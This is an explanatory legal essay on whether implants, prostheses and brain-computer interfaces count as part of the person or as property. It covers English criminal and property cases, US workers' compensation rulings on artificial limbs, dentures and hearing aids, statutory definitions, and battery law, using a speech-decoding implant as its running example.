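# How courts classify implants, prostheses and brain-computer interfaces, and what this implies for AI

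## Why does a device in the body trouble the law?

Many people live with an artificial body part or implanted device, such as a replacement hip, a pacemaker or a prosthetic leg. When someone breaks the device, takes it away or reads data from it, a court may have to decide how to classify it. Judges and legislators have treated such devices as part of the person, property, products and sources of data. A prosthesis is an artificial replacement for a body part, worn outside the body or placed inside it. An implant is a device that a surgeon puts inside the body. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer and records brain activity or stimulates the brain.

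One man's BCI shows the difficulty. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and it has paralysed him and badly slurred his speech. In 2023, aged 45, he joined a clinical trial in which surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. Wires run out through his skin to computers on a cart. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Software that turns recorded brain signals into words, commands or scores is called a decoder. A synthetic voice modelled on his old one can read the sentence aloud. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that over nearly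 two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, averaged 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

Suppose a burglar smashes the cart of computers. He hasn't touched the man or the electrodes, so the obvious charge is damage to the computers, but the man can no longer talk to his family as he did that morning. The burglar might instead cut the wires an inch from the man's scalp, or leave everything intact and copy the recordings. The system runs continuously from brain tissue to the cart, and a lawyer has to decide which parts of it to treat as part of the person.

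A device in the body troubles the law because of the person-thing divide, the legal assumption that everything the law deals with is either a person or a thing, and not both. Judgments and statutes rarely state this assumption. In *Everyday Cyborgs*, Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018) find it in how English law is organised, where assault and medical negligence concern persons while land law and the sale of goods concern things.

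Deliberately breaking a device is criminal damage if the law treats the device as a thing, but assault if the law treats it as part of a person, and assault can carry a much longer sentence. In the English sentencing bands that Quigley and Ayihongbe compared in 2018, significant criminal damage carried at most 12 weeks in custody, while assault causing actual bodily harm could bring 51 weeks in its second-lowest band.

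Compensation differs too. The owner of damaged goods can recover the cost of repair or replacement, plus resulting losses such as the hire of a substitute. Personal injury, meaning legally recognised harm to a person's body or mind, also allows payments for pain and lost abilities. The 2018 tariff for those payments ran from £1,950 for certain orthopaedic injuries to £322,060 for very severe brain damage. If the burglar's victim has only a property claim, they can recover the cost of the computers but mostly can't be compensated for the lost conversations.

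The same split applies to ownership. People can sell, lend and license things, but nobody can own a living human body, not even their own. In *Yearworth and others v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal said that the rule that people cannot sell themselves or be sold comes from this principle. Privacy law raises a similar problem. A heart rate is plainly information about a patient, but a pacemaker's battery level looks like information about an object, even though the patient's life may depend on the battery.

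### From wooden legs to brain implants

A wooden leg, the subject of a 1926 court ruling, straps to the stump and carries the wearer's weight. An artificial hip does similar mechanical work inside the body, where it replaces the natural joint. UK surgeons perform about 100,000 hip replacements a year, according to a 2018 High Court judgment published by the National Archives. A myoelectric arm is more complex, with sensors that detect electrical activity in the wearer's remaining muscles and motors that move the artificial hand in response.

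Pacemakers monitor the heart's rhythm and send small electrical pulses to correct it. An implantable defibrillator does the same, and can also deliver a strong shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously disordered. Both are closed-loop devices, which sense the body's state and adjust their own treatment without any action by the patient or a doctor. An insulin pump that calculates doses from a glucose monitor's readings is also a closed-loop device. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, and a deep brain stimulator sends pulses into brain tissue, for instance to calm a tremor. Many of these devices now run software and send data by radio to a hospital or manufacturer.

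BCIs vary mainly in how close they get to the brain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews electrodes that pierce the brain, lie on its surface or sit inside its veins, and describes all three as only beginning to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home. Other BCIs, such as the consumer headset in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, a Chilean case about brain data, need no surgery but pick up weaker signals through the skull. *Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 China's regulator gave what is thought to be the world's first commercial approval of an implanted BCI, for a device that helps people with spinal cord injuries move their hands. It also reports that many brain implants fail within their first year.

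Whether a device is inside or outside the body doesn't settle whether it belongs with persons or with things. Hospitals use external pacemakers, in which the box sits outside the patient while its wires pass through the skin and along the blood vessels into the heart. Surgeons remove and replace faulty implants. And the man with ALS relies on a cart of computers outside his body far more than a wearer relies on a cosmetic artificial eye, which sits in the socket but does nothing for sight.

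### Fingers under a jacket

The English case that lawyers cite on this question concerned a man's hand, not a device. According to Casemine's summary of *R v Bentham*, a man broke into his former employer's bedroom on the morning of 24 May 2002. He had pushed one hand up inside his zipped jacket so that the bulge looked like the muzzle of a gun, and he threatened to shoot unless he got money and jewellery. He admitted the robbery, but prosecutors also charged him with possessing an imitation firearm, which the Firearms Act 1968 defines as anything that has the appearance of a firearm.

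The prosecution argued that, given its purpose, the Act should cover a real gun, a toy or a hand, because a victim who believes there is a gun is just as frightened in each case. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both accepted that a hand in a jacket could count as an imitation firearm. Bentham received 18 months on that charge, to run alongside five years for the robbery.

In 2005 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, quashed the conviction in *Regina v Bentham*. The offence requires possessing something, and the court held that people can possess only what is "separate and distinct" from themselves. An unsevered finger is part of the person, so the person cannot possess it, even if it looks like a gun through a jacket. The judges refused to stretch the Act's words to serve its purpose, because the words were plain and Parliament had not made it a crime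 to pretend to have a gun. One of them, Lord Rodger, also cited the Roman maxim that nobody owns his own limbs.

A robber named John Williams soon relied on *Bentham* to challenge his firearms conviction. In 1999 he had held up a supermarket with a bottle hidden in a carrier bag, claiming it was a gun, and the firearms charge had required the judge to impose a life sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction in *R v Williams* (2006). It held that *Bentham* did not apply, because a bottle is a thing separate from the robber's body, and whether it looked like a gun was an ordinary question of fact.

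An artificial hand falls between the finger and the bottle. If Bentham had made his bulge with one, the whole appeal would have depended on whether it was "separate and distinct" from him, and neither judgment explains how to tell. A hand that unstraps at night looks a lot like the bottle, but one anchored in the bone and wired to the nerves is harder to classify. The word "unsevered" suggests that attachment is the test, but attachment comes in degrees, which the judges in *Bentham* had no reason to consider.

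### Integrated persons and integrated goods

Quigley and Ayihongbe base their thesis on this gap. They call people with attached or implanted devices "integrated persons", because biological and technological parts now work together in one body. Many of the devices are "integrated goods", physical objects that also run software and collect, analyse and transmit data. They argue that the divide between persons and things no longer accurately describes an integrated person with integrated goods. The divide blurs further the more closely a device is joined to the body, the more of the body's work it does, or the more the wearer depends on it. If the device keeps its wearer alive, they say, the divide disappears completely.

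*Introducing Everyday Cyborgs 2.0*, a later account of the same research from the University of Birmingham, distinguishes four ways a device can be joined to a person. It can take over a bodily function, become part of the person's sense of who they are, help them move around, as an artificial leg does, or keep them alive.

The claim about life-sustaining devices is the boldest part of the argument, and it is hasty. A hospital ventilator also keeps a patient alive, yet hardly anyone would call it part of the patient. Dependence must therefore combine with something else to distinguish a pacemaker, perhaps its place under the skin or the fact that it goes wherever the patient goes. Quigley and Ayihongbe offer a scale with several dimensions and no cut-off point. This shows that a sharp line is artificial, but a judge would still need to know where on the scale to draw one.

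They acknowledge that, when they wrote, no English court had ruled on the property status of a device once it was implanted in or integrated with a body. They say *Bentham* reflects the general assumption, but in a different context. Their argument is therefore largely a prediction about how badly existing categories would perform.

They also report Goold and colleagues' reply that existing law can be made to work. If someone steals or breaks a prosthesis lying on a table, the ordinary law of theft and criminal damage applies. If the prosthesis is attached to its wearer, the same act could be a common assault, since that offence has never required bodily injury. The wearer could also sue for trespass to the person or for negligence. On this view, courts can choose between the categories of person and thing according to the circumstances, and they don't need a third.

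Quigley and Ayihongbe accept much of this, and agree that the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, adapts well. Their remaining practical worry is that a property claim might pay for a one-of-a-kind nerve-linked arm but not for most of what its owner has lost. They also dislike, on philosophical grounds, having to pretend that the arm is wholly one thing or the other. The practical worry seems stronger, because a legal category can be a fiction and do no harm, provided the right person gets the right remedy.

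In 2026 it was still unclear whether an implanted pacemaker belongs to the National Health Service or to the patient, according to Quigley, who leads a seven-year project on the subject. Green's *Getting under the skin of medical devices and the law* quotes Quigley as attributing this to a "hybridity" of person and thing that the law does not yet adequately take into account. Quigley also says that the common law evolves, and that it needs only an "imaginative judge" in a high enough court to adapt the older principles. This is fairly close to Goold's position.

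### One dispute at a time

A court considers what a pacemaker is only to decide a particular claim between two parties. The judges in *Yearworth* said explicitly that whether something can be owned must be decided in context.

Six men with cancer had stored sperm at a Bristol hospital before chemotherapy. In June 2003 the storage tanks ran low on liquid nitrogen and the samples thawed. The hospital admitted carelessness but argued that there was nothing to compensate, because the loss was neither a personal injury nor damage to property. The Court of Appeal agreed that the loss was not a personal injury, calling it a fiction to treat damage to something outside the body as a bodily injury. But it held that the men owned the sperm for the purposes of a negligence claim.

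Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled on nearly the same facts in 1993 and reached the opposite conclusion, that destroying a man's stored sperm physically injured him. The English judges noted that German law at the time allowed compensation for non-financial loss only for personal injury or loss of liberty, so a property claim would not have helped him. Each court put the sperm in the category that allowed a claim to go forward. This reasoning does not depend on the sperm being biological, so it could also apply to a device.

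The law can therefore classify a single pacemaker in several ways at once. A safety regulator treats it as a product, and a patent office treats it as an invention. *Patents over ‘technologies’*, a 2025 article, explains that European law bars patents on the human body but treats a device intended for the body as something made outside it. A judge trying an attack on the wearer might consider the same pacemaker part of the wearer. These classifications need not conflict, because the regulator, the patent office and the judge are deciding different questions.

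The rulings also carry different weight. A foreign ruling can persuade an English judge but is not binding. A ruling of the highest court binds the courts below it, but only on the point it decided, and later judges help determine what that point was. *Bentham* settled the meaning of possession in one section of a firearms statute, but four years later the judges in *Yearworth* cited it for the much wider proposition that people do not possess their own bodies.

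A legislature can decide by statute whether damage to a device counts as personal injury. New Zealand's accident compensation statute, which the New Zealand Court of Appeal quoted in *ACC v AZ* (2023), defines personal injury to include damage, other than wear and tear, to dentures or to prostheses that replace a part of the human body. Someone there whose artificial leg breaks in an accident does not need to argue that the leg is part of their person. The wording fits a pacemaker less well, since a pacemaker does not replace the heart.

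Official guidance is weaker than either, though people often act on it as if it were law. A British health department notice of 1983 declared that an implant belongs to the patient, but Quigley and Ayihongbe doubt that the notice had any firm legal basis. Scholars make the most confident statements, and a patient's lawyer could put their arguments to a judge, but the judge would be free to ignore them. *The ethics of explantation* (2021) proposes that a person has essentially the same type of right to an implant that replaces a body part as to the original part. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues write in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) that, on many accounts, a brain implant and the AI running it become part of the person in a strict sense, just like an organ.

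## Is a broken prosthesis a personal injury?

American judges have answered this question many times, mostly in disputes over workers' compensation. Each state has a scheme under which an employer, or more often its insurer, pays for injuries that workers suffer on the job, whoever was at fault. The money covers medical treatment and part of the lost wages but not belongings, so a worker who falls off a ladder and smashes a watch gets nothing for the watch. If the same fall breaks an artificial leg, the insurer has a financial reason to argue that the leg is a belonging too.

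The sums are often small, and one leading case concerned a $264.80 hearing aid. But the judges had to decide whether the device was part of the person or a thing, because the worker's claim usually depended on the answer.

### Two artificial legs

The Supreme Court of Colorado answered no in a few sentences in *London Guarantee & Accident Co. v. Industrial Commission* (1926). Chambers had damaged his wooden leg in an accident, and the state's industrial commission awarded him compensation. The court cancelled the award because Colorado's statute covered only personal injuries, which the judges took to mean injuries to the person. They noted that criminal law uses the phrase in the same way. "A wooden leg is a man's property, not part of his person," wrote Justice Denison. He did not record how the leg broke or whether Chambers could work without it, and neither fact matters if the leg is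 property.

Six years later a similar claim succeeded at the California Supreme Court in *Pacific Indemnity Co. v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1932). John Driscoll drove a team of horses. In May 1930 the horses shied, he lost his balance, and his artificial leg caught and broke beyond repair. He couldn't do his job without an artificial leg and couldn't afford a new one. The commission awarded him $383.44 for the months up to October, then $19.45 a week, plus a replacement leg.

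Since 1919, California's statute had defined injury to include "injuries to artificial members". The insurer therefore argued that the statute was unconstitutional, because the state constitution allowed compensation for injuries to workers but not for damage to their possessions. It relied on the Colorado case. The California judges replied that Colorado's statute had mentioned only personal injuries, and that the Colorado court had decided its case without discussion. They conceded that without the words about artificial members, the commission might have had no power to pay Driscoll.

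They spent most of their opinion arguing that where a constitution has two reasonable meanings, judges should accept the one the legislature chose. But they also argued the merits. When a worker loses a natural leg, the scheme supplies an artificial one to relieve the consequences of the accident. Driscoll's accident left him in the same position, with a stump he couldn't use and a need for an artificial leg. The judges called it absurd to refuse him because the leg he lost was wooden. They added that the constitution covered "injury or disability", and that a man who could work before his leg broke and couldn't afterwards was plainly disabled.

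The court rejected the insurer's warning that claims for clothes, tools and cars would follow. Compensation, it said, extends to every part of the body, "natural or artificial, which is essential to its proper functioning", and a body can function without tools. Driscoll won only in part. The court set aside the open-ended weekly payments and sent the case back, because he was entitled only to a new leg and to compensation for the time he had gone without one through no fault of his own.

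### A substitute or a mere aid

The first of the claims the insurer had predicted was for glasses. Lee Crawford damaged his in an industrial accident, and the commission awarded him the cost of new lenses. His lawyers could quote the court's own 1932 opinion in support, since glasses are essential to the proper functioning of a short-sighted person's eyes.

In *California C. I. Ex. v. Industrial Acc. Com* (1939), usually called *California Casualty*, the Supreme Court of California looked up "artificial" and "member" in Webster's dictionary and concluded that an artificial member must replace a natural part of the body. Under the resulting substitute-or-aid test, the judge decides whether the damaged thing was "a substitute for, or a mere aid to" a natural part. A glass eye, false teeth or a dental bridge is a substitute. Glasses are an aid, because the wearer still has eyes, however poor.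 The court also classed corsets, trusses, ear horns and knee braces as aids. It said that being essential doesn't make something an artificial member, because a winter coat would then count as one.

The test is easy to apply to a leg or a tooth, but it drops the best argument of 1932, when Driscoll won partly because he couldn't work without his leg. The court accepted that Crawford couldn't do his job properly without his glasses, but said this was not the test. A worker with a broken glass eye would be paid because it replaced a natural eye, even if they could work just as well without it, while a device the worker depends on all day may not qualify. This is a defensible reading of "artificial members", but it explains what it means to hurt somebody less well than the earlier reasoning did.

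Devices that do part of an organ's job are difficult to classify. A pacemaker corrects the rhythm of a heart that is still beating, so an insurer could call it an aid, though its wearer may die without it. The wearer's lawyer would answer that it replaces the heart's own faulty timing. The test does not specify whether the natural part is the whole organ or the function that failed.

Courts elsewhere have distinguished prostheses from aids differently. The Florida Supreme Court's 1993 opinion in *Cash v. Universal Rivet*, published by Justia, defined a prosthetic device as an artificial substitute for a "missing or defective" natural part, with a fairly permanent functional or cosmetic purpose. A surgical staple in the shoulder did not qualify because it only held tissue together, like a metal stitch. The court did count hearing aids, along with dentures and artificial limbs, as substitutes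 for natural parts, whereas the Californian judges had classed the ear horn, the hearing aid's predecessor, as a mere aid. *NSW Court of Appeal upholds knee replacement ruling* (Lleonart, 2018) reports that judges in New South Wales, Australia, classed a surgically implanted knee as an "artificial aid", which helped a railway worker claim the cost of the operation 17 years after his injury. Under the Californian test, an artificial knee would clearly be a substitute.

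Courts also consider what a replacement part is made of. In *Colonial Oaks Apartment v. Hood* (1996), a Florida District Court of Appeal held that a corneal graft is not a prosthetic device because it is living tissue. Robinson's *Connecticut* (2020) recounts the case of a Connecticut police officer who developed heart disease that qualified for compensation, had a transplant, and claimed an award for total loss of his heart. The state's supreme court held that the new heart was a natural replacement and not a prosthetic device, in effect treating it as his own, and that he should be compensated for a 23 percent impairment instead of 100 percent.

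### Dentures

Pennsylvania's judges went further than California's, although their statute's definition of injury did not mention artificial parts. In *Baker v. Pittsburgh Forgings Co* (1959), heard by the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, a heavy piece of steel had struck Maurice Baker on the head, causing concussion, cutting his scalp and breaking his dentures. The statute defined injury as "violence to the physical structure of the body". It also required employers to furnish prostheses for six months, which the employer said covered only prostheses needed because of an accident, not ones the worker already had.

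The court disagreed. It said that dentures help their wearer to eat and speak, and become "as much a part of the human body as the original teeth". It said the same of artificial limbs. This is the most generous statement about devices in any of these cases, and it contradicts the Colorado sentence about the wooden leg. But Baker also had a concussion and a bleeding scalp, so the court did not have to decide what he would have received if the steel had hit only his teeth.

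Two years later, in *Southern Electric, Inc. v. Spall* (1961), a majority of the Supreme Court of Florida agreed with the Colorado court. Florida's statute covered "personal injury or death by accident" and did not mention devices. The court held that artificial limbs and other prosthetic devices "are personal property and not a part of the person", and that covering them would mean adding words to the statute. It reasoned that the legislature could easily say so if it wanted to cover them. One judge dissented without giving reasons.

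The majority also claimed that courts in every state with a similar statute had refused compensation, but its support for this was weaker than the claim suggests. It cited four cases and did not mention *Baker*. In one of the four, *California Casualty*, the worker lost because glasses are not artificial limbs, but the court said that a broken artificial eye would qualify.

In New York the argument depended on the history of one section of the statute. A cleaner fell from a chair while washing a window and hit her chin and lip on the sill. She needed four or five stitches, and her upper and lower dentures were destroyed. The statute required employers to provide an injured worker with treatment, including false teeth, but another sentence referred to devices needed "in the first instance" because of the injury. The insurer argued that she had needed false teeth long before she fell.

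The New York Appellate Division's *Claim of La Rose v. Hof* (1967) traced that phrase to 1939, when legislators added it together with a clause saying that employers "shall not be liable" for replacements. In 1944 they changed "not" to "also", making employers liable, and apparently left the older phrase in place although it no longer had a purpose. The sponsor of a 1965 amendment had written that people who must use such appliances come to depend on them, and that depriving an injured worker of one adds to the injury. The court ordered the insurer to pay for the claimant's new dentures without needing to hold that her old ones had been part of her body. It treated the new dentures as part of the treatment the accident required, to make her whole and let her eat more or less normally.

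### The accompanying-injury rule

Baker and the charwoman both had cuts as well as broken dentures. This coincidence gradually became the accompanying-injury rule, under which damage to a prosthesis qualifies as a personal injury only if the same accident also hurt the living body.

The Supreme Court of South Carolina adopted a clear version of it in *Corbett v. South Carolina Department of Youth Services* (1992). Mary Corbett tried to stop a fight between two young people in the department's care, and a blow to the mouth injured her lip and broke her dentures. South Carolina's definition was as brief as Florida's and covered only "injury by accident" in the course of employment. The judges described two lines of cases, one starting with the Colorado leg and one with *Baker*, and called the second "more progressive" and more persuasive. They held that Corbett could recover the cost of her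 dentures because they replaced a natural part, were attached to her at the time and broke in an accident that also caused physical injury. The judges described this rule as much narrower than the law in many other states, but said that their statute allowed nothing broader.

The court cited the New York case as holding that dentures fall within the meaning of physical injury when another bodily injury accompanies the damage. That is broader than what the New York judges wrote. They decided only what an employer must provide to a woman with a cut lip.

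In *Behl v. General Motors* (1970), the Michigan Court of Appeals gave the fullest explanation of why a cut lip should make the difference. David Behl said he slipped on a bolt in the yard, lost his balance and dropped his dinner bucket. As he bent to pick it up, his hearing aid fell off his ear and broke. He won $264.80 before the hearing referee and the state's appeal board, but then lost in court.

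The judges gave two practical reasons for requiring a bodily injury. The first, borrowed from Larson's treatise on workers' compensation, is to avoid processing a claim every time somebody drops their glasses. The second is that the requirement makes fraud harder. A worker who breaks a hearing aid at the weekend can keep the pieces and report an accident at work on Monday, but a broken arm needs a doctor at once, so it is harder to pass off as a work injury.

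Both reasons are sensible for small, cheap things that come off easily, but they are much weaker for legs. Driscoll could hardly have broken his artificial leg at home and then walked to work to report it, and people don't drop artificial legs several times a year. A dishonest worker who is prepared to invent an accident can probably also invent a sore knee. A court worried about trivial claims could treat glasses and hearing aids separately, as several legislatures have done.

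The Michigan judges refused compensation where no bodily injury was "either suffered or threatened", wording under which a near miss might be enough. They may have chosen it because of an earlier decision by the state's appeal board, which had awarded compensation to a man after a swinging chain hoist hit him on the forehead and damaged the frame of his glasses. Later statements of the rule tend to require actual harm.

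The rule's harshest result came in Tennessee. Phillip Coldwell had lost a leg above the knee after a motorcycle accident in 1979. In December 1998 he climbed down from a small towing vehicle at work, took a step and heard a pop. The foot of his prosthesis had broken. He felt no pain, left work early to look for a replacement, and returned the next day. The trial court awarded him the cost of a new foot.

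In the Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Phillip Coldwell v. Hartford Casualty Ins. Co* (2001), a special appeals panel reversed that award because earlier cases required some bodily harm, and Coldwell had suffered none. Tennessee's judges had defined an injury as a change in any part of the system that causes harm or pain, or that reduces the natural use of any bodily capability, and a man who can't walk has arguably lost the use of one. Coldwell's prosthetist had recommended replacing the whole prosthesis seven months earlier, but his health insurer had refused to pay. The compensation insurer might therefore have been asked to buy a replacement that was already due, although the prosthetist saw no visible wear in the foot. The panel did not base its decision on this history.

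It contrasted Coldwell with the worker in *Downs v. The American National Fire Insurance Co.* (1992), whose artificial elbow had fractured inside the arm. The fracture caused immediate pain and required surgery to prevent further damage. The employer's insurer had to pay for the surgery and the new elbow. Both devices broke at work and neither could feel anything, but the elbow, unlike Coldwell's artificial foot, had living tissue around it.

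The rule favours implants without mentioning them, because a broken implant usually hurts and replacing it means cutting the patient open. In the Texas Workers' Compensation Commission's *APD 020035* (2002), an accident had torn tissue in a man's penis and made his penile implant malfunction, and the appeals panel accepted that his injury included the implant. The panel repeated that damage to a device alone is generally not enough to count as an injury. It also said that whether the body was hurt too is basically a question of fact for the hearing officer, so a good deal depends on how the worker describes the accident.

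### An artificial hip in Colorado

The wooden-leg case came up again in a Colorado court in 2007. Charles Bodine had had several left hip replacements, none related to his work. In June 2005 he felt a pop in the hip as he got out of his company truck, and he fell. Doctors found that the prosthesis had shifted, and surgeons replaced it. His employer quoted the sentence about the wooden leg and argued that Bodine had suffered no injury to his person because only the device was damaged.

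In *American Appliances, Inc. v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office* (2007), the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled for Bodine. It didn't try to overrule the 1926 case, and as an intermediate appeal court it couldn't have, because that decision came from the state's supreme court. It acknowledged that the statute still required a personal injury, but relied on later legislation to get around the old case. The trade magazine Insurance Journal (2007) ran a headline saying that injuries "even to prosthetic parts" deserve compensation, which wrongly suggests that the ruling put an end to the 1926 case.

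The legislature added a provision on prostheses in 1973, long after the wooden-leg case. Amendments in 1991 and 1994 then separated external devices from internal ones. The employer must supply one replacement for an external device where "the injury results in" damage to it. Under the 1994 text, an implant may be replaced when the treating doctor considers this necessary. From this the judges concluded that the 1926 ruling "applies, if at all," to external prostheses. Bodine's was internal, so the ruling didn't bar his claim.

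The employer reasonably argued that the statute applies only when an injury damages a device, not when a damaged device causes the injury. The judges answered that this order of events matters only under the provision on external devices. The employer's general duty to provide medical treatment covered Bodine's new hip because he needed it to relieve the effects of his fall.

The judge who first heard the case found that the claim was for an injury to Bodine's hip. But surgeons had replaced his natural joint years before, so the part that shifted was the prosthesis. Calling this an injury to his hip treats the implant as part of him, at least in ordinary speech. The appeal court accepted the finding without discussing it, and so never had to say whether an artificial hip is property.

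If an accident injures a Colorado worker and damages an artificial leg, the statute provides a replacement. If it damages only the artificial leg, the sentence from 1926 may still be the law, though the words "if at all" suggest that the 2007 judges doubted it.

### Legislatures change the definition

The Florida judges had said that the legislature could easily cover prosthetic devices, and it later did. *Mullins v. 7-Eleven, Inc* (2009), a Florida District Court of Appeal case about a ruptured implant, describes a statute that counts damage to dentures, glasses, prosthetic devices and artificial limbs as injury if it results from an accident that qualifies for compensation. Kentucky's courts refused compensation for a broken artificial leg in 1951, but in 2001 the Tennessee panel listed Kentucky among the states with a statute allowing it. In 1970 the Michigan judges counted eleven such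 statutes besides California's. Nearly half of them required either that the worker was wearing the device or that the accident also hurt the body. Ohio covered glasses broken "while they are on his face".

Alaska's 1964 definition, which the Michigan judges quoted, is among the broadest. Under it, injury includes damage to dentures, hearing aids, glasses and any other prosthetic device that "functions as a part of the body". A worker therefore doesn't have to show that their body was also hurt, and glasses count even though they don't replace an eye.

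California's legislature kept parts of the 1939 ruling and discarded others. Section 3208 of the Labor Code, last amended in 1971 (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 3208*, 2019), counts damage to artificial members, dentures, hearing aids, glasses and "medical braces of all types" as injury (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*, 2025). The court had classed braces as mere aids, so the legislature dropped that part of the test. However, the scheme pays for glasses and hearing aids only if the damage accompanies an injury that causes disability. This condition addresses Larson's worry about dropped glasses without restricting claims for artificial legs. It is not perfectly logical, since dentures are also easy to drop and have no such condition.

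Congress made a similar choice for federal employees. The text published by the Department of Labor defines injury to include damage to medical braces, artificial limbs and other prosthetic devices, and covers time lost while they are repaired or replaced. This is close to what the Californian court allowed Driscoll. According to an amendment note reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress added these devices in a later amendment that excluded glasses and hearing aids unless the damage comes with a personal injury that needs medical services.

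Missouri's wording is the strangest and perhaps the most accurate, because it treats a prosthesis as both property and part of the body's structure. Its statute defines injury as violence to the body and to the personal property "used to make up the physical structure of the body", such as artificial limbs, glass eyes and even glasses. The courts seem to have managed without the legislators choosing between person and thing.

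### When the leg simply wears out

Treating a prosthesis like a natural leg has a drawback for the wearer, as *Herbert Robbins v. Webco, Inc* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2012) shows. Robbins had lost his lower right leg to cancer at 19. In 2004, at an earlier job, his artificial knee shattered during heavy lifting, and he got the toughest replacement available, rated for 350 pounds. He later assembled components for Webco, carrying loads of under 50 pounds up to 30 times a day. In June 2008, the knee's hydraulic pump failed while he was working, and an inspection showed that the whole prosthesis was worn out.

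Robbins argued that because the statute defines a broken prosthesis as an injury, his employer had to replace any prosthesis that broke at work. The court rejected this argument because the definition puts natural and artificial parts "on equal footing". Missouri law requires employers to pay for an injury only if work was its main cause. An employer doesn't have to pay for a natural knee that gives out at work after years of ordinary use, so it doesn't have to pay for an artificial one either. Experts said such a prosthesis lasts about four years, and Robbins had worn his all the time, including while hunting, fishing and mowing the lawn.

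The reasoning is consistent, but the comparison with a natural knee is limited. No one expects a natural knee to fail every four years, and a worker can't buy a tougher one. Robbins received the legal protection given to body parts for a prosthesis with the lifespan of a manufactured object.

Robert Bender, by contrast, won his case in the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia (*Robert D. Bender v. WVSR, Inc*, 2023). He had lost his right leg because of a workplace injury in 1998, and the compensation scheme had paid for every artificial leg since. In April 2021 he hurt his back in a car accident unrelated to work. Five months later his prosthesis stopped bending. The administrator blamed the car accident and refused to replace the prosthesis, but his prosthetist said the leg had worn out through routine use. The court ordered a replacement. West Virginia's statute requires the payer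 to replace worn-out artificial limbs, crutches, hearing aids and glasses that the scheme supplied, regardless of the time limits on other claims.

Bender's prosthetic leg counted as treatment for his 1998 injury, so nobody needed to decide whether it was part of him. The treatment continues for as long as he needs a leg. When a device has a short life, this helps the wearer more than having it declared a body part. But it helps only people whose original injury happened at work, so it would not have helped Robbins, who had lost his leg to cancer.

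### The same accident under four rules

Suppose a worker falls at work and the only dispute is whether the insurer must pay for a damaged device. The table applies Colorado's original reasoning, California's 1939 test, the accompanying-injury rule as Tennessee's panel applied it, and Alaska's definition. Some entries extend a rule to facts its judges never considered.

| Rule | External leg breaks, no other harm | External leg breaks and the worker is bruised | Implanted hip shifts, causing pain | Glasses break, no other harm |
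|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property rule (Colorado, 1926) | No | No, though treatment for the bruise qualifies | Doubtful: the pain may qualify, but the hip looks like property | No |
| Substitute-or-aid test (California, 1939) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accompanying-injury rule (Tennessee, 2001) | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Devices listed by statute (Alaska, 1964) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Tennessee rule produces the oddest result. A bruise that heals in a week may entitle a worker to the price of an artificial leg, even though the bruise isn't why the worker needs one. The implanted hip qualifies for compensation under every rule except the oldest, but the reason varies by rule. It qualifies because it replaced a joint, because it hurt when it moved, or because the statute covers it.

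A speech BCI is harder to classify. The man with ALS who speaks through a decoder has a full-time job, and a colleague could knock over his cart of computers. On the Colorado reasoning, he would have lost only property. Under the Californian test, his lawyer would call the system a substitute for the nerves that used to drive his speech, while the insurer would call it an aid to a mouth and throat he still has. Under the Tennessee rule, he would get nothing if the electrodes stayed in place and he felt no pain. Alaska's phrase about a device that "functions as a part of the body" would help him most, because it doesn't require the device to be inside the body or even strapped to it.

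Even that phrase follows the words "breakage or damage", and in all of these cases something solid had broken, torn, shifted or worn out. A faulty software update could make the decoder produce gibberish without damaging the computers. He would be as unable to speak as if the hardware had broken, but in Missouri his lawyer would have to persuade a judge that the update was "violence" to his prosthesis.

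## Is an attack on a device an attack on the person?

Most of the compensation cases began with accidents, and the worker didn't have to show that anyone was at fault. Someone who deliberately grabs or breaks another person's prosthesis may have committed a crime, and the wearer may also be able to sue, for example for battery, which means intentionally touching a person without permission. Battery doesn't require an injury, and American courts have long held that it doesn't require contact with the skin either.

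### A plate in a buffet queue

Emmit Fisher, a NASA mathematician, was attending a meeting at the Carrousel Motor Hotel. He was queueing for the buffet lunch when Robert Flynn, who managed the hotel's club, snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club could not serve a Negro. Flynn did not touch him. Fisher testified that he was highly embarrassed and hurt in front of his associates, but he did not claim to have feared injury. A jury awarded him $400 for the humiliation and another $500 because Flynn had acted maliciously. The trial judge overrode the verdict, and an appeal court upheld that decision because there had been no physical contact and no fear of any.

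In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court restored the full $900 in damages. It relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential American summary of the law on civil wrongs, which extends battery to contact with anything so connected with the body that people customarily regard it as part of the person. The Restatement's examples are clothing, a cane and "anything directly grasped by the hand".

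The rule protects the holder's dignity, and it hardly matters what the object is. Fisher would have gained nothing from a property claim, because the plate presumably belonged to the club and nobody suggested that Flynn had damaged it. The judges also had a practical reason to call the snatching a battery. In 1953 their court had refused to let people sue for intentional interference with their peace of mind alone, but it allowed damages for mental suffering caused by an established wrong such as battery.

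A prosthetic leg strapped to its wearer is much more closely connected with that person than a buffet plate is with a man holding it in a queue. Someone who wrenches the leg off therefore very probably commits a battery, even if the leg is undamaged and a hospital owns it. The case is weaker for a leg propped against the bed at night, since nobody is wearing or holding it. The cart of computers used by the man with ALS falls between the two, because wires connect it to his head but most people would not customarily regard a cart as part of a person.

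The judges in *Fisher* treated contact with the plate as contact with Fisher, so they could compensate him without deciding whether the plate was part of his body. A court could treat a prosthesis the same way.

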